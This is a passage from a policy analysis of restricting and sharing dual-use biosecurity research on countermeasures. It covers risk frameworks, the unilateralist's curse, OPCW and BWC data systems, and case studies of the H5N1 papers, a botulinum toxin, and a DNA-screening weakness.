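The worst plausible outcome also matters. Lewis and colleagues compare the mousepox paper with the paper on the supposedly untreatable toxin. A toxin doesn't spread from person to person, so they saw it as a possible weapon of terror and leaned towards at least limited disclosure. A smallpox virus that defeated the vaccine could threaten civilisation, so they would demand a much stronger reason to publish.

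They add that uncertainty about the size of a hazard is usually a reason for caution, because underestimating it does more harm than overestimating it. This is sensible when the worst outcome is a pandemic, but less convincing for the toxin, where withholding the data limited how many laboratories could check what turned out to be a false alarm.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, take a similar approach in more detail. They focus on AI research but draw comparisons from several fields. On the attacker's side, they consider whether an attacker would have had the knowledge anyway and whether that attacker could understand and apply it. The least capable attackers can't use a paper, and the most capable could have made the discovery themselves, so publication most helps the attackers in between, in what the paper calls a "Goldilocks zone".

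On the defender's side, Shevlane and Dafoe also ask how many more people would work on a solution if they knew about the problem, whether an effective solution exists, and how costly it would be to get it to everyone who needs it. Software companies can often fix a flaw in weeks and send the repair to users over the internet, so publishing the flaw after a short delay usually helps defenders. At the other extreme, Shevlane and Dafoe point out that there is still no vaccine against HIV. If nobody can use a finding to build a defence, publishing it helps defenders much less.

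Agents D and E fall between these cases. Publishing the failure might attract drug developers, but a new antidote can take many years to develop, and hospitals must then buy it, store it and train people to use it. The attacker has the advantage until all this is done. Announcing a failure would be much safer if hospitals could deal with it by switching to an existing drug.

Shevlane and Dafoe consider only the effects on security, not the general benefits of open science, such as faster progress and public scrutiny. They say these benefits might justify publishing even when attackers gain more than defenders. An editor can use their framework to judge which side a paper helps more, but would still need to decide how much weight to give the other benefits.

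Atanda and colleagues designed a procedure for weighing these harms and benefits at their own centre at RAND, and warn that it would not be sufficient for laboratory research without changes. Before submitting a proposal, the lead researcher fills in a form of ten questions, usually in less than half an hour. It covers what hazardous information the project might produce, who could misuse it, how bad the harm could be and what good the same information might do. If the project goes ahead, the researcher completes a second form of 16 questions within eight weeks of the start, and no later than the midpoint. At the end, before publication, the researcher repeats both forms in case the project has turned up something unexpected.

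The organisation's leaders review the forms and make the decisions. In difficult cases they can convene an independent review entity, a panel of internal and outside experts, but it only advises them. The leaders and the researcher use two scores from one to five, for the likelihood and the consequences of misuse, to place the work in one of four risk groups on a grid. Researchers may publish low-risk work as usual. For intermediate risk, they publish the results without hazardous parts such as methods or sensitive data. For high risk, they share the results only with selected people who need them. For critical risk, they don't do the research.

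A great advantage of the procedure is that it starts while researchers can still change a project. It also leaves a record of who decided what. But a researcher who answers "no" to the first question has little more to do, so the procedure relies on the same awareness that Rappert found lacking. The remedy for intermediate risk works better when the danger lies in a method than when it lies in a failure, because cutting the methods section would leave the line about D and E in place. An organisation that wants to publish its work also makes the final decision on whether publication is safe.

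Atanda and colleagues themselves warn that the grid can give a risk of one in 10,000 and a risk of one in 100 the same lowest likelihood score, even though the expected harm differs by a factor of 100. They advise particular care with events that are very unlikely but very severe. Because an organisation would most want a framework for these events, they recommend calculating expected value directly as well as using the grid.

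### When many people can publish

All three frameworks help one person or group make a decision, but several may hold the same finding. Suppose ten laboratories independently discover that a treatment fails against D, and that publishing would do more harm than good. If each laboratory has a 90% chance of correctly deciding not to publish, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or about 35%. At least one therefore publishes in about 65% of such cases, even though each laboratory is usually right.

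When many people are free to publish a finding and any one of them can make it public, the least cautious decides for everyone. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. The laboratory that publishes may be no more reckless than the others, and may only have made a mistake that one of them was likely to make.

The ten laboratories could do much better by agreeing to follow a majority. The group would then be wrong only if more than half of them were wrong at once, which would happen about once in 7,000 cases if their errors were independent. But they would have read the same literature and might well make the same mistake, so the improvement would be smaller. They would also have to find out that they shared a secret without revealing it, which is one reason for having a trusted body that scientists can consult in confidence.

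The curse also affects a common defence of publishing, that somebody else will soon do it anyway. Each of the ten laboratories could truthfully say this, and if they all acted on it, the finding would come out. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore exclude the argument and want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to adopt. This is good advice if the field can coordinate, but otherwise a laboratory that stays silent may give up the benefits of publishing without preventing any harm.

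Giving more people the power to block a paper creates the opposite problem. If an employer, a funder, a journal and a government office could each stop a useful paper, and each independently did so by mistake one time in ten, about a third of useful papers would never appear. The most cautious of them would decide. The unilateralist's curse is a reason for people to pool their judgements, and it doesn't favour publication or secrecy in general. It matters less for much countermeasure research, because the developer may be the only one who has tested the treatment.

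### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how these considerations fit together. For each way of handling a finding, let

value = benefit − (probability of misuse × loss if misuse happens).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that open publication of the five-agent paper would bring a benefit of 100 and carry a 0.02 probability of misuse. Managed access would reduce that probability to 0.002, but also reduce the benefit to 80, because some useful readers would never get approval. Withholding the paper would still bring a benefit of 10, because the laboratory could use its own results, and would leave a 0.0005 probability of misuse, because the results could leak. The loss from misuse is the same in all three cases and is the number to vary.

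| Loss if misuse happens | Open publication | Managed access | Withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 80 | 78 | 9.5 |
| 10,000 | −100 | 60 | 5 |
| 45,000 | −800 | −10 | −12.5 |
| 60,000 | −1,100 | −40 | −20 |

Moving from open publication to managed access gives up 20 units of benefit and reduces the probability of misuse by 0.018. This is worthwhile if misuse would cause a loss of more than about 1,111 units (20 / 0.018). Moving from managed access to withholding gives up another 70 units but reduces the probability by only 0.0015, so it is worthwhile only if the loss would exceed about 46,667 units.

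But managed access already has a negative value above 40,000, and by then so do the other two options. In this example, withholding is the best option only when all three have negative values. A possible loss large enough to justify complete secrecy is also large enough to suggest that the laboratory shouldn't have done the work. If the work is already finished, the laboratory has to choose the least bad option, which is withholding above 46,667. This is another reason to review projects at the start.

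If the units are lives, the thresholds can be compared with past attacks. The Tokyo attack killed 13 people and the anthrax letters killed five, both far below 1,111, so somebody who expects future attacks to resemble these would publish openly. Somebody who is thinking about an engineered pandemic would estimate far more than 46,667 deaths and would not begin the research. People can therefore agree on every probability in the table and still disagree about publication because they have different attacks in mind.

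The result also depends heavily on how well managed access works. If approved users are careless and the probability of misuse under managed access is 0.01 instead of 0.002, managed access beats open publication only above a loss of 2,000, and withholding beats managed access above about 7,368. Withholding keeps a positive value up to a loss of 20,000, so it is the best policy for losses between about 7,368 and 20,000. If managed access is instead secure but so slow that its benefit falls to 40, open publication remains the better choice up to a loss of about 3,333.

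The same calculation can account for the argument about hands-on skill. If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye are right that papers convey much less than people fear, perhaps all three probabilities should be a tenth as large. Every threshold would then be ten times as high, and open publication would be the best choice up to a loss of about 11,111.

The probabilities should cover only the misuse that comes from doing and disclosing the work. Some attackers would choose D anyway, by luck or from a textbook. Adding the probability of their attacks to all three options would not change which option was best, but it would make each look worse than it is. A laboratory might then abandon useful research because of attacks it could not have prevented.

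Nobody can measure that extra probability well. As Rappert describes the task, reviewers must estimate whether unspecified people will use a finding to develop some unspecified harmful capability at an unspecified time. The grid that Atanda and colleagues use would not help, because 0.02, 0.002 and 0.0005 would all get the lowest likelihood score. The loss is nearly as uncertain, since it depends on the attacker's choices and on how well hospitals respond. On the benefit side, Rappert notes that discussions of dual-use research usually assume that research will improve health.

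It is easier to study how well managed access works. An organisation that holds restricted research can record how many people apply to see it, how long they wait, what they do with it and how often material is known to have leaked. These records would not include unnoticed leaks, but they would replace at least some of the guesswork in the middle column.

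## How do the existing data banks and standard declarations work?

The treaties on chemical and biological weapons already have central data banks on defences and standard forms that governments fill in. None of these systems collects individual countermeasure studies, so their records can't show whether a restricted data bank for such studies would work. But they give some idea of how many governments would contribute, how much they would reveal, and whether anyone would check or use what they submitted.

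### The OPCW's protection databank

Article X of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which covers protection and assistance, required the OPCW's secretariat to set up a data bank within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force in 1997. The data bank was to hold "freely available information concerning various means of protection against chemical weapons", along with anything else that members chose to provide. According to the OPCW's *The Content of the Protection and Assistance Databank and Its Use* (2025), the Protection and Assistance Databank dates from December 2006, about nine years after the deadline.

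The databank is now online behind a password. The OPCW's *Status of Implementation of Article X of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2026) describes it as a service for members' national authorities (the government offices that carry out the treaty) and diplomatic missions to the OPCW. A doctor or university researcher would have to go through one of these offices.

Members can submit requests for training and other support, offers of help to a country under attack, annual declarations about their protective programmes, and freely available information about protection, such as research or medical treatment. Each member sees only its own requests, offers and declarations, but all members can see the freely available information. The OPCW does not vouch for the accuracy or completeness of that information, so if two governments submitted contradictory advice on treating the same poisoning,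 readers would have to work out which was right.

This arrangement avoids most information hazards because members share only what is already public, but that also limits what they can gain. The databank may save them a search or lead them to a document they would never have found, but it won't include unpublished results, such as a failed test of the same antidote by a laboratory in another country.

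The annual declarations are meant to make national protective programmes more transparent. Members had no agreed form for them until the OPCW's *Submission of Information Regarding National Programmes Related to Protective Purposes* (2004). Fourteen of its 20 questions have yes-or-no answers. One covers government research in eight fields, including protective clothing, detection and medical countermeasures, with a pair of boxes for each. A government with one antidote chemist ticks the same box as one with a large research institute. Another question covers training with "real CW agent or simulants", so a yes could mean a nerve agent or a harmless substitute. The last question has space for references to publicly available scientific papers only.

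These answers show how many governments say they work on medical countermeasures, but not which treatments the laboratories have tested, or against what. The form therefore exposes no gaps in the defences, but nobody could use it to compare results.

Under the 2004 decision, members can ask the secretariat for another member's declaration even if they can't see it on the website, and the secretariat provides it subject to the treaty's confidentiality rules. The member that files a declaration has the final say over its classification, according to the OPCW (2008). Members can also send classified declarations outside the databank, in which case the secretariat records only whether the member has declared a protective programme.

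By the end of 2025, 165 of the 193 members had filed at least one declaration. In 2025, 69 members (36%) filed. Of these, 17 reported that they had no protective programme or measures, so only 52 declared any protective work. The United States, Russia, China and Britain filed that year, but Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea did not, so the members that didn't file aren't all small countries with little to report.

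Nearly two-thirds of governments still don't file, even though filing is a legal duty, the form is short, and the secretariat sends repeated reminders. They are unlikely to contribute more to a voluntary bank that requires detailed records of individual studies. Laboratories might contribute more readily than governments if they got useful results from other laboratories in return.

### The analytical database

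The OPCW also runs a Central Analytical Database, which has much stricter quality control. It is a library of chemical signatures, the characteristic measurements that laboratory instruments produce from known substances. An analyst with an unknown sample searches the library for a matching signature.

A Validation Group of analytical chemists evaluates proposed entries, and the Executive Council, a committee of member governments, decides whether to add them. The Council also decides when to remove entries, as in the OPCW's *Lists of Approved Data Recommended for Removal* (2025). Members can collect a certified copy of the latest release on a disc or memory stick at the organisation's headquarters, or request a download (OPCW, 2026).

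Checking a signature is easier than checking an antidote study, because another laboratory can analyse the same substance and compare the results. To repeat an antidote study, a laboratory needs animals, money and permission to handle the agent. But a panel like the Validation Group could at least check that the study's record was complete and that its conclusions followed from its data.

The contentious entries are for chemicals relevant to the treaty but not on its lists. The Validation Group evaluated about 350 sets of data on unlisted chemicals that never went to the Council for approval, and later decided to review them (OPCW, 2025). The Council did approve some data on unlisted chemicals in July 2025, in the OPCW's *Lists of Newly Validated Data on Non-Scheduled Chemicals* (2025). Even when these data are in the library, inspectors may use them only if the inspected country agrees.

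The case for including unlisted chemicals in the library is strong. The treaty's ban on poisoning people covers them too, and an analyst can't match a sample to a signature that isn't there. But an inspected government may fear that a match with a chemical it uses legally will look like an accusation or reveal what one of its factories makes.

Either decision by the Council also creates an information hazard. Adding an entry reveals that experts consider the chemical relevant to weapons. If the chemical is left out, anyone with a copy of the library can see that it is missing. Governments faced much the same choice over listing Novichoks, and confidentiality only partly controlled what became public. The Executive Council kept its January 2019 decision on those agents confidential, but Canada's ambassador described the outcome on Twitter, as The Moscow Times' *Chemical Weapons Agency Agrees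 to Ban Soviet-Era Nerve Agents* reported.

### The Biological Weapons Convention's forms

The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 but has no system for verifying that members comply. In 1986 members agreed instead to exchange information every year through standard forms called "confidence-building measures". UNODA's *Confidence Building Measures*, a guide from the UN's disarmament office, lists the current forms: laboratories and defence research (form A), unusual outbreaks (B), the publication of results (C), legislation (E), past weapons and defence programmes (F), and vaccine factories (G). Members dropped form D, on contacts between scientists, in 2011. The forms are due by 15 April and cover the previous calendar year.

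Every member can read every other member's forms, and each decides whether the public may read its own. This system is more open than the OPCW's databank, and participation is higher even though members have no legal duty to file. *BWC Confidence-Building Measures* (Shearer et al., 2024) reports that 104 members filed in 2023, the first time the number had passed 100. The comparison suggests that making a declaration compulsory isn't enough to get governments to file it, though openness may not be the reason for the higher participation.

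Shearer and colleagues interviewed 53 people between May 2023 and January 2024. Of these, 38 worked on or with national delegations and 15 were independent experts. The sample probably leans towards people who care about the forms, because about half of the invitations to delegations went unanswered and most of the governments that took part had long records of filing them.

Many interviewees thought too few governments took part. Before 2021, no more than half of the members filed in any year. A government's first report takes the most work, because somebody has to find out which laboratories, ministries, universities and companies do relevant research. After that, officials can update the previous year's answers. Of the 128 members that had first filed by 2020, 88 filed in at least half of the following years. Some interviewees saw the forms as an obligation and others as entirely voluntary.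 The forms are officially described as "politically binding", which can be read either way.

Interviewees also doubted that the reports were accurate and complete. They worried most about governments that might deliberately leave out prohibited work, but some errors are innocent. For example, governments disagree about what counts as biodefence, so the same project could appear on one country's form A and not on another's. Interviewees said the forms might also miss important research done outside the highest-security laboratories. Staff numbers and floor space once helped to identify large weapons programmes, but they are less useful now that a small laboratory can do similar work.

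No central office looks for such problems. The treaty's Implementation Support Unit, the small staff that collects the forms, has neither the mandate nor the resources to analyse them, and members have no formal way to ask one another about unclear answers. Governments can file in any of the UN's six official languages. One interviewee recalled an estimate that translating every report by hand would cost about $1 million a year, nearly half of the treaty's annual budget.

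Outside experts could do some of this reading, but only 31 of the 104 reports from 2023 are public. Interviewees pointed out that governments often disclose similar or more sensitive information to other international bodies, and that some may not realise their reports are restricted. A 2024 website update added automatic translation, but only for public reports, because the translation relies on outside software. This makes the restricted reports, which already have the fewest potential readers, the hardest to read. A restricted bank of countermeasure studies could also go unread if its approved users had no time and nobody else had access.

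Governments benefit from filling in the forms, even if nobody else reads them. Several delegations told Shearer and colleagues that collecting the answers helped them understand their own country's research and find gaps in their laws. A country might benefit in the same way from a private inventory of its countermeasure studies.

### Plans to reform the forms

*Enhancing Transparency for Bioscience Research and Development* (Stiefel, Essix and colleagues, 2025), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security organisation, sets out options for reform. Modest changes include replacing open text with tick-boxes for routine information, training the officials who fill in the forms, and having the Implementation Support Unit publish an annual analysis. A more ambitious option is to make declarations compulsory, in a standard format, and to check them through audits, third-party inspections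 or public sources.

Tick-boxes would probably bring in more forms, but the OPCW's declaration, which already consists mostly of tick-boxes, shows how little information they provide. Audits would address a more serious weakness, which is that a country can file reports while hiding a weapons programme. Stiefel and colleagues list Russia among nine countries that have filed every year since 1987, but the Soviet Union was still secretly developing biological weapons when it filed the first of those reports. An auditor might have found evidence of that work, though the Soviet Union would presumably have tried to keep auditors away from it.

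Other proposals would change what the forms cover. Russia has suggested adding military biological work that a country does abroad, as well as factories that make animal vaccines. Several of the people Shearer and colleagues interviewed considered this politically motivated and feared that it would cast suspicion on legitimate aid. Some interviewees preferred to replace lists of published papers, which anyone can search for online, with descriptions of research programmes. This would make the form on defence research more informative but also more sensitive, because a description of current work may show which threats a government takes seriously and has not yet solved.

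A government could protect such details by restricting part of its report and publishing the rest, as several delegations suggested. This would be better than the present system, under which a government must either publish or restrict the whole report.

Arms Control Law's *Biological weapons* considers giving the forms to the international biological safety agency proposed by Kazakhstan. The agency could receive governments' reports on laboratories and defence programmes and act as a go-between. The article also envisages the agency processing reports of unusual outbreaks and sending the information to all members as quickly as possible. An agency with its own staff could do the reading that the Implementation Support Unit can't, but members would have to agree to create and fund it.

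These changes are unlikely to happen quickly. A working group of the treaty's members has a mandate from 2023 to 2026 to develop proposals for a review conference in 2027. Shearer and colleagues thought the group was unlikely to have time to redesign the forms, and suggested setting up a separate group to do it between 2028 and 2031.

### Proposals closer to countermeasure research

The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, a panel of 25 scientists, has come closer to proposing a common store of knowledge about treatments. It helped hold a workshop in Paris in September 2016, described in its *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board's Workshop on Chemical Warfare Agent Toxicity* (2016). The participants found plenty of literature on responding to chemical incidents but little international standardisation. Some emergency workers were not allowed to use countermeasures that others stockpiled,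 and procedures written for soldiers were not always best for civilians.

The workshop suggested a reference collection of guidance sorted by intended reader. Ambulance crews could then find advice meant for them without reading a military manual. The collection would hold guidance on responding to incidents, not a record of each experiment behind it. The workshop also suggested that the secretariat and the board might update some of the OPCW's technical documents, but it did not say who would check new entries or whether any should be restricted.

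The board has also recommended that the OPCW monitor research on medical countermeasures and decontaminants for nerve agents and use the findings in training. *Advice on assistance and protection from the Scientific Advisory Board* (Timperley, Forman and colleagues, 2018), published in a scientific journal, presents this advice and reviews treatments. The recommendation would make the OPCW responsible for following the research, but it would not require laboratories to report results in a common format or submit unpublished ones. Neither the OPCW nor the authors accept liability for the paper's accuracy.

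Training may be a safer way to spread much of this knowledge. The OPCW ran 55 training and similar activities on protection in 2025, for more than 1,100 participants. An instructor can teach doctors to recognise a poisoning and give the standard treatment without listing every agent the treatment has failed against. Such a course would be less useful to researchers, who need to know about the failures.

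France, Senegal and Togo have proposed SecBio, a platform for the Biological Weapons Convention that would combine a searchable repository with a learning module and a forum for experts. According to *Assessing the SecBio Platform Proposal for the Biological Weapons Convention* (Ilchmann and Revill, 2022), the repository would hold laws, standards, best practices and scientific publications on biosafety (preventing accidents with biological agents) and biosecurity (preventing their theft or misuse). Although SecBio would not be a bank of countermeasure studies, anyone building such a bank would face many of the same practical problems.

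Ilchmann and Revill warn that collecting material takes resources and a repository needs clear limits on what it holds. Searching one large index of scientific papers for "biosafety" or "biosecurity" produced more than 20,000 results, including more than 2,000 papers in each of 2020 and 2021. Somebody would have to decide which belonged in the repository, label them consistently and keep the labels up to date. Ilchmann and Revill recommend asking the intended users what they need before building the repository.

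A repository also needs someone to check what goes into it. VERTIC, a research organisation that works on treaty verification, keeps a database of more than 1,500 documents on biological weapons legislation. Senior experts assess new documents and compare them with other public sources. SecBio would depend on voluntary contributions from governments and international organisations, but in all the successful examples that Ilchmann and Revill describe, a central body maintains the collection. They also warn that enthusiasm for voluntary sharing tends to fade, and that technical material on sensitive topics raises security problems even when it comes from public sources.

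None of these proposals would let an approved researcher look up two studies of the same antidote and see why one succeeded and the other failed. The advisory board's collection would hold guidance, SecBio would hold mostly public documents, and the revised treaty forms would describe whole programmes.

### A sample form

A common format for countermeasure studies would need more detail than the OPCW's tick-boxes but less than a full laboratory record. This invented example uses the paper on agents A to E.

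| Field | Sample entry | What it helps readers compare | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of defence | Treatment given after exposure | Studies of similar defences | Almost nothing |
| Test subjects | Two animal species | Whether species explains a difference in results | Almost nothing |
| Measure of success | Survival after a fixed period | Whether two teams mean the same thing by "works" | Almost nothing |
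| Delay before treatment | Medium, on a shared three-step scale | Whether timing explains a difference in results | When the treatment stops working, if the study covers several delays |
| Agents tested | A, B, C, D and E | Whether studies cover the same threats | Which threats defenders expect |
| Result for each agent | Works against A, B and C; fails against D and E | Which treatment is best for each agent | The gap in the defences |
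| How the team reproduced the threat | Full record held at the laboratory | Why careful teams still disagree | Practical methods |
| Independent repeat | One, with the same result | How far to trust the study | Confirmation that the gap is real |
| Work on a remedy | None | Where developers should put their effort | How long the gap may last |

A public catalogue could list each study's type of defence, test subjects and measure of success at little risk. Researchers could use it to find similar work and contact the laboratory, which might save them from repeating a study. They still couldn't tell which treatment was better without the results for each agent, which would also show where the defence fails.

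Some catalogue fields are harmless alone but reveal sensitive information when combined. If the public catalogue listed all five agents tested and, to help doctors, named the three that the treatment worked against, anyone could identify the two it failed against. Specialists could probably guess the five agents even if the catalogue didn't list them, so the bank would have to keep the successes private as well as the failures.

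A standard form also makes omissions easier to notice. An ordinary paper can leave out an experiment without drawing much attention, but an entry marked "restricted" under a fixed heading invites the reader to ask why. Suppose a bank held 100 results, 20 of them failures, and named the one treatment and one agent tested in each. If it restricted only the failures, an attacker would know that every restricted result was a failure. If it also restricted 20 successes chosen at random, half of the restricted results would be failures. If it restricted all 100, the label would reveal nothing beyond the overall failure rate of 20%.

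It would therefore be safer to restrict the same fields in every record, whatever the study found. But then doctors and the public would no longer learn about the successes from the bank, and neither would attackers whom a good defence might have deterred. Health authorities could publish treatment advice separately, as long as the updates didn't point to the failures.

Someone would still have to see the complete records to check them. A small panel modelled on the OPCW's Validation Group could do this. Members of that group need expertise in analytical chemistry but don't have to work for an OPCW-approved laboratory. Independent reviewers would be harder to find for antidote research because so few laboratories do it. A reviewer might be judging a rival's work or learning about a weakness that their own government would like to keep secret. The panel would also need authority to act on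 what it found. The Validation Group had finished evaluating those 350 sets of data on unlisted chemicals but could not add them to the library without the Council's approval.

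## What happened when access to single findings was restricted?

Scientists and journals have tried to withhold parts of single findings, though nobody has yet run a restricted bank of countermeasure studies. In 2011 an American advisory board wanted two teams to cut details from their papers on H5N1, a bird flu virus that the teams had altered to spread between mammals. Two years later a journal published reports of a new botulinum toxin without its genetic sequence. In 2025 *Science* published a paper on a weakness in the software companies use to screen DNA orders, while a non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), kept the sensitive data.

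| | H5N1 papers | Botulinum toxin | DNA screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld | Nothing in the end, though the board had asked for cuts | The toxin's genetic sequence | Sensitive data and software |
| Decision-makers | An advisory board, two journals and two governments | The researchers and one journal | The researchers, with the journal's agreement |
| Access | Nobody set up a way to share the details | Some laboratories received the bacterium | Applicants whom IBBIS approves |
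| Time | Five to six months from the board's advice to publication | At most about five years until outside tests | About two years for the paper, with no fixed end for the data |
| Outcome | Full publication of revised papers | Existing antitoxin turned out to work | Companies widely adopted a repair before publication |

### The H5N1 papers

H5N1 has killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it doesn't spread easily between people. At a conference in Malta in September 2011, the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier announced that his group had altered the virus so it could pass through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study how influenza might spread among people. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes him calling the altered virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". He submitted a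 paper to *Science*, and at about the same time Yoshihiro Kawaoka, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, sent *Nature* a paper with similar results.

The journals asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded both studies, to review the manuscripts, and NIH passed them to the government's biosecurity advisory board. In December 2011 the board voted unanimously against publishing either paper in full. It wanted the authors to remove details that would help someone repeat the experiments, and it wanted a way to give those details to researchers with a legitimate need. According to the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Improving biosecurity* (2013), this was the first time anyone had advised against publishing a scientific article in full for security reasons. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* explains that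 the board had no legal authority over the articles, so it could only advise.

The board thought the possible benefits, such as better vaccines or earlier detection of dangerous mutations in birds, did not justify the security risk. Members also worried about accidents in laboratories that tried to repeat the work, though *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* describes this as a secondary concern at first. Some critics thought the board's advice did not go far enough, because they believed scientists should never have made the viruses. They wanted the researchers and NIH to explain why anyone needed to study a mutant that did not exist in nature.

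Many influenza specialists thought the board had overreacted. The researchers pointed out that the infected ferrets had become only mildly ill and none had died of the infection. Lewis and colleagues note that every mutation in Fouchier's virus already existed in some wild strain, though no single strain had them all, so the same virus might arise naturally. Supporters of publication also said that laboratories monitoring bird flu needed to know which mutations to look for.

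That last argument is a good reason to tell monitoring laboratories what the mutations are, but it doesn't show that everyone else needs to know. The board had largely accepted the argument when it asked for an access arrangement, so much of the dispute about redaction was over whether anyone could run one.

In January 2012 the researchers announced a 60-day pause in their experiments. After a meeting at the World Health Organization in February, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries wrote a letter calling for full publication. A few days later the US government asked the board to consider revised manuscripts, which contained more information about how easily the viruses spread. In late March the board recommended publishing both. Kawaoka's paper came out on 2 May, and Fouchier's followed in June.

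### Why did nobody share the details privately?

The board said it changed its mind because the research was less dangerous than it had first seemed. Ken Berns, a geneticist on the board, gave another reason in *One Study, Two Paths*. He said members had found that "they couldn't make redaction work" because there was no good international way to get the details to the people who needed them and "no agency was willing to take it on". Both reasons may be true, and nobody can say how the board would have voted on the revised papers if there had been a workable way to share the details.

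An agency that did take it on would have struggled to keep the details private, because a journalist could have used freedom-of-information law to request the passages that the journals had cut. According to the National Academies, the government does not have to collect research from scientists to answer such a request. A university or private organisation could therefore have kept the details from being released under that law, as long as it didn't give the government a copy.

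A private keeper of the mutation details would still have faced export controls, and might have needed a licence to send the details to a foreign flu laboratory. *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits* says the controls would have kept the information from international health partners, including members of a pandemic influenza partnership run through the World Health Organization. These partners were among those who most clearly needed it.

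The Dutch government treated publication as an export. It told Fouchier that he needed a licence to send out his paper under a European regulation meant to stop the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Researchers were astonished, because the regulation exempts basic scientific research and nobody had used it for a life-science manuscript before. His employer, Erasmus Medical Centre, applied for the licence under protest and received it at the end of April 2012.

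Erasmus then challenged the requirement and lost. In September 2013 a Dutch court ruled that the regulation's priority was preventing the spread of weapons, so the exemption for basic research should be read narrowly. It also decided that Fouchier's work wasn't basic research, because it had the practical purpose of showing that the virus could become airborne. By that reasoning, most countermeasure research on controlled agents would also need a licence, since its purpose is nearly always practical. A licensing office only decides whether a paper may be released, and the Dutch rules didn't establish who would keep withheld details or how to choose who should see them.

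The dispute did not lead anyone to build the missing arrangement. In March 2012 the US government introduced a policy that let funders ask researchers to make voluntary redactions. The White House later told the National Academies that no agency had reported using such redactions. In April 2012 the government rewrote the advisory board's charter, removing its role in giving guidance on specific experiments that raised new or complex problems. Five years later, Imperiale and Relman were still suggesting to the National Academies that scientific societies could take charge of sensitive results, perhaps through the InterAcademy Partnership, an international network of science academies.

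The failed attempt at redaction may also have discouraged some scientists. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye warned that researchers might avoid American funding if the government could block their papers, and noted that Fouchier's next study included a statement that NIH had not funded it. They also feared that other countries would suspect the United States of using such restrictions to hide weapons work. Imperiale and Casadevall mention surveys suggesting that young scientists may be avoiding this kind of virology because of the continuing controversy. That controversy was also about whether the experiments were safe, so any such avoidance can't be attributed to the attempted redaction alone.

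### The botulinum toxin

Botulinum toxin is a nerve poison produced by bacteria, and doctors treat the poisoning with antitoxins. Scientists knew of seven types until 2013, when researchers reported an eighth in two papers in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases*. They said that its genetic sequence differed substantially from the others and that the existing antitoxins did not neutralise it. If they were right, doctors had no effective antitoxin for people poisoned by the new type.

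The researchers asked the journal to let them publish without putting the sequence in a public database, because it might help somebody obtain the toxin. The journal agreed and promised to keep the sequence confidential until an antidote was available. The papers therefore reported the antitoxin's failure but left out information that an attacker could use to exploit it. This made sense for doctors and hospital planners, who needed to know that their antitoxin might not work but had no use for the sequence.

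Withholding the sequence was much worse for the laboratories that might have developed a new antitoxin. The journal would release the sequence once a treatment existed, but Lewis and colleagues argue that withholding it severely limited how many groups could work on one. The restriction therefore made that condition harder to meet. Other laboratories also could not easily check whether a new treatment was needed.

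Once other laboratories received samples of the bacterium, they found that existing antitoxin did neutralise the toxin. They also disagreed with the original papers about how far its sequence differed from the known types. Neither Lewis and colleagues nor Imperiale and Casadevall say when the samples changed hands. The original papers appeared in 2013 and Imperiale and Casadevall described the correction in March 2018, so the other laboratories waited at most about five years for samples, and possibly much less.

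Imperiale and Casadevall still think withholding the sequence was responsible, given how serious the threat appeared, although it delayed the check and would have delayed a treatment if the threat had been real. Paul Keim, who wrote a commentary on the new tests, was more critical. In a passage that Lewis and colleagues quote, he says that scientists have an ethical duty to let others counter a potential harm, and that it is wrong "to impede research competitors for personal, professional, or commercial motives". He doesn't accuse anyone by name in that passage, but a laboratory that has the only samples of an important toxin gains from keeping them, even if it has excellent security reasons to do so, which makes it a poor choice to decide who else may work on them.

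A few capable laboratories with samples were enough to correct the error, so there was no need to give everyone the sequence. If two of them had tested the antitoxins before publication, the journal might have avoided both the false alarm and the restriction. The journal had no obvious way to arrange such tests. Imperiale and Casadevall had called for a national board to help journals with these decisions, but in 2018 there still wasn't one.

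### The weakness in DNA screening

Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen orders for dangerous sequences. While preparing for a workshop in October 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, his colleague Bruce Wittmann and the protein scientist David Baker tested whether this software would recognise a toxin that an AI tool had redesigned. The software missed nearly all of the redesigned versions, according to The Tech (2025), a student newspaper at MIT. The researchers studied the proteins only on computers, so they did not show that the redesigned versions would be poisonous.

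At the workshop, the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council told the researchers they probably shouldn't distribute their paper. They decided to follow a practice from computer security, in which people who find a flaw keep it confidential until a repair is ready. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, by Horvitz, they spent ten months working in confidence with partners, including DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers, to understand the weakness and develop a repair. *Science* published the paper on 2 October 2025, after companies had widely adopted the repair.

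*The Paraphrase Project*, a page on Horvitz's website, says that the updated software can flag even redesigned versions of dangerous proteins. Microsoft describes the screening as "significantly more AI-resilient", so it may still miss some, and some companies may still lack the "widely adopted" repair. The details could therefore still have helped an attacker when the paper came out. The researchers consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts about what to publish. Some wanted full transparency so that other scientists could repeat and extend the work, while others wanted to hold more back.

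*Science* published the paper, and IBBIS took charge of the sensitive data and software. Researchers who want them must tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they plan to do. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and approved researchers sign an agreement that includes a promise not to disclose the material. IBBIS keeps the material in tiers according to how hazardous it is and can declassify it when the risk falls. There are also provisions for passing it to another trusted organisation if IBBIS can no longer manage it. Microsoft says the researchers provided an endowment to pay for the programme permanently.

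These rules address several of the objections that Philip Campbell of *Nature* raised against selective circulation, since IBBIS holds the data and a committee decides who may see them. His worry about leaks is harder to address. A non-disclosure agreement may deter a careless researcher and gives IBBIS grounds for complaint after a leak, but it can't make the leaked information secret again.

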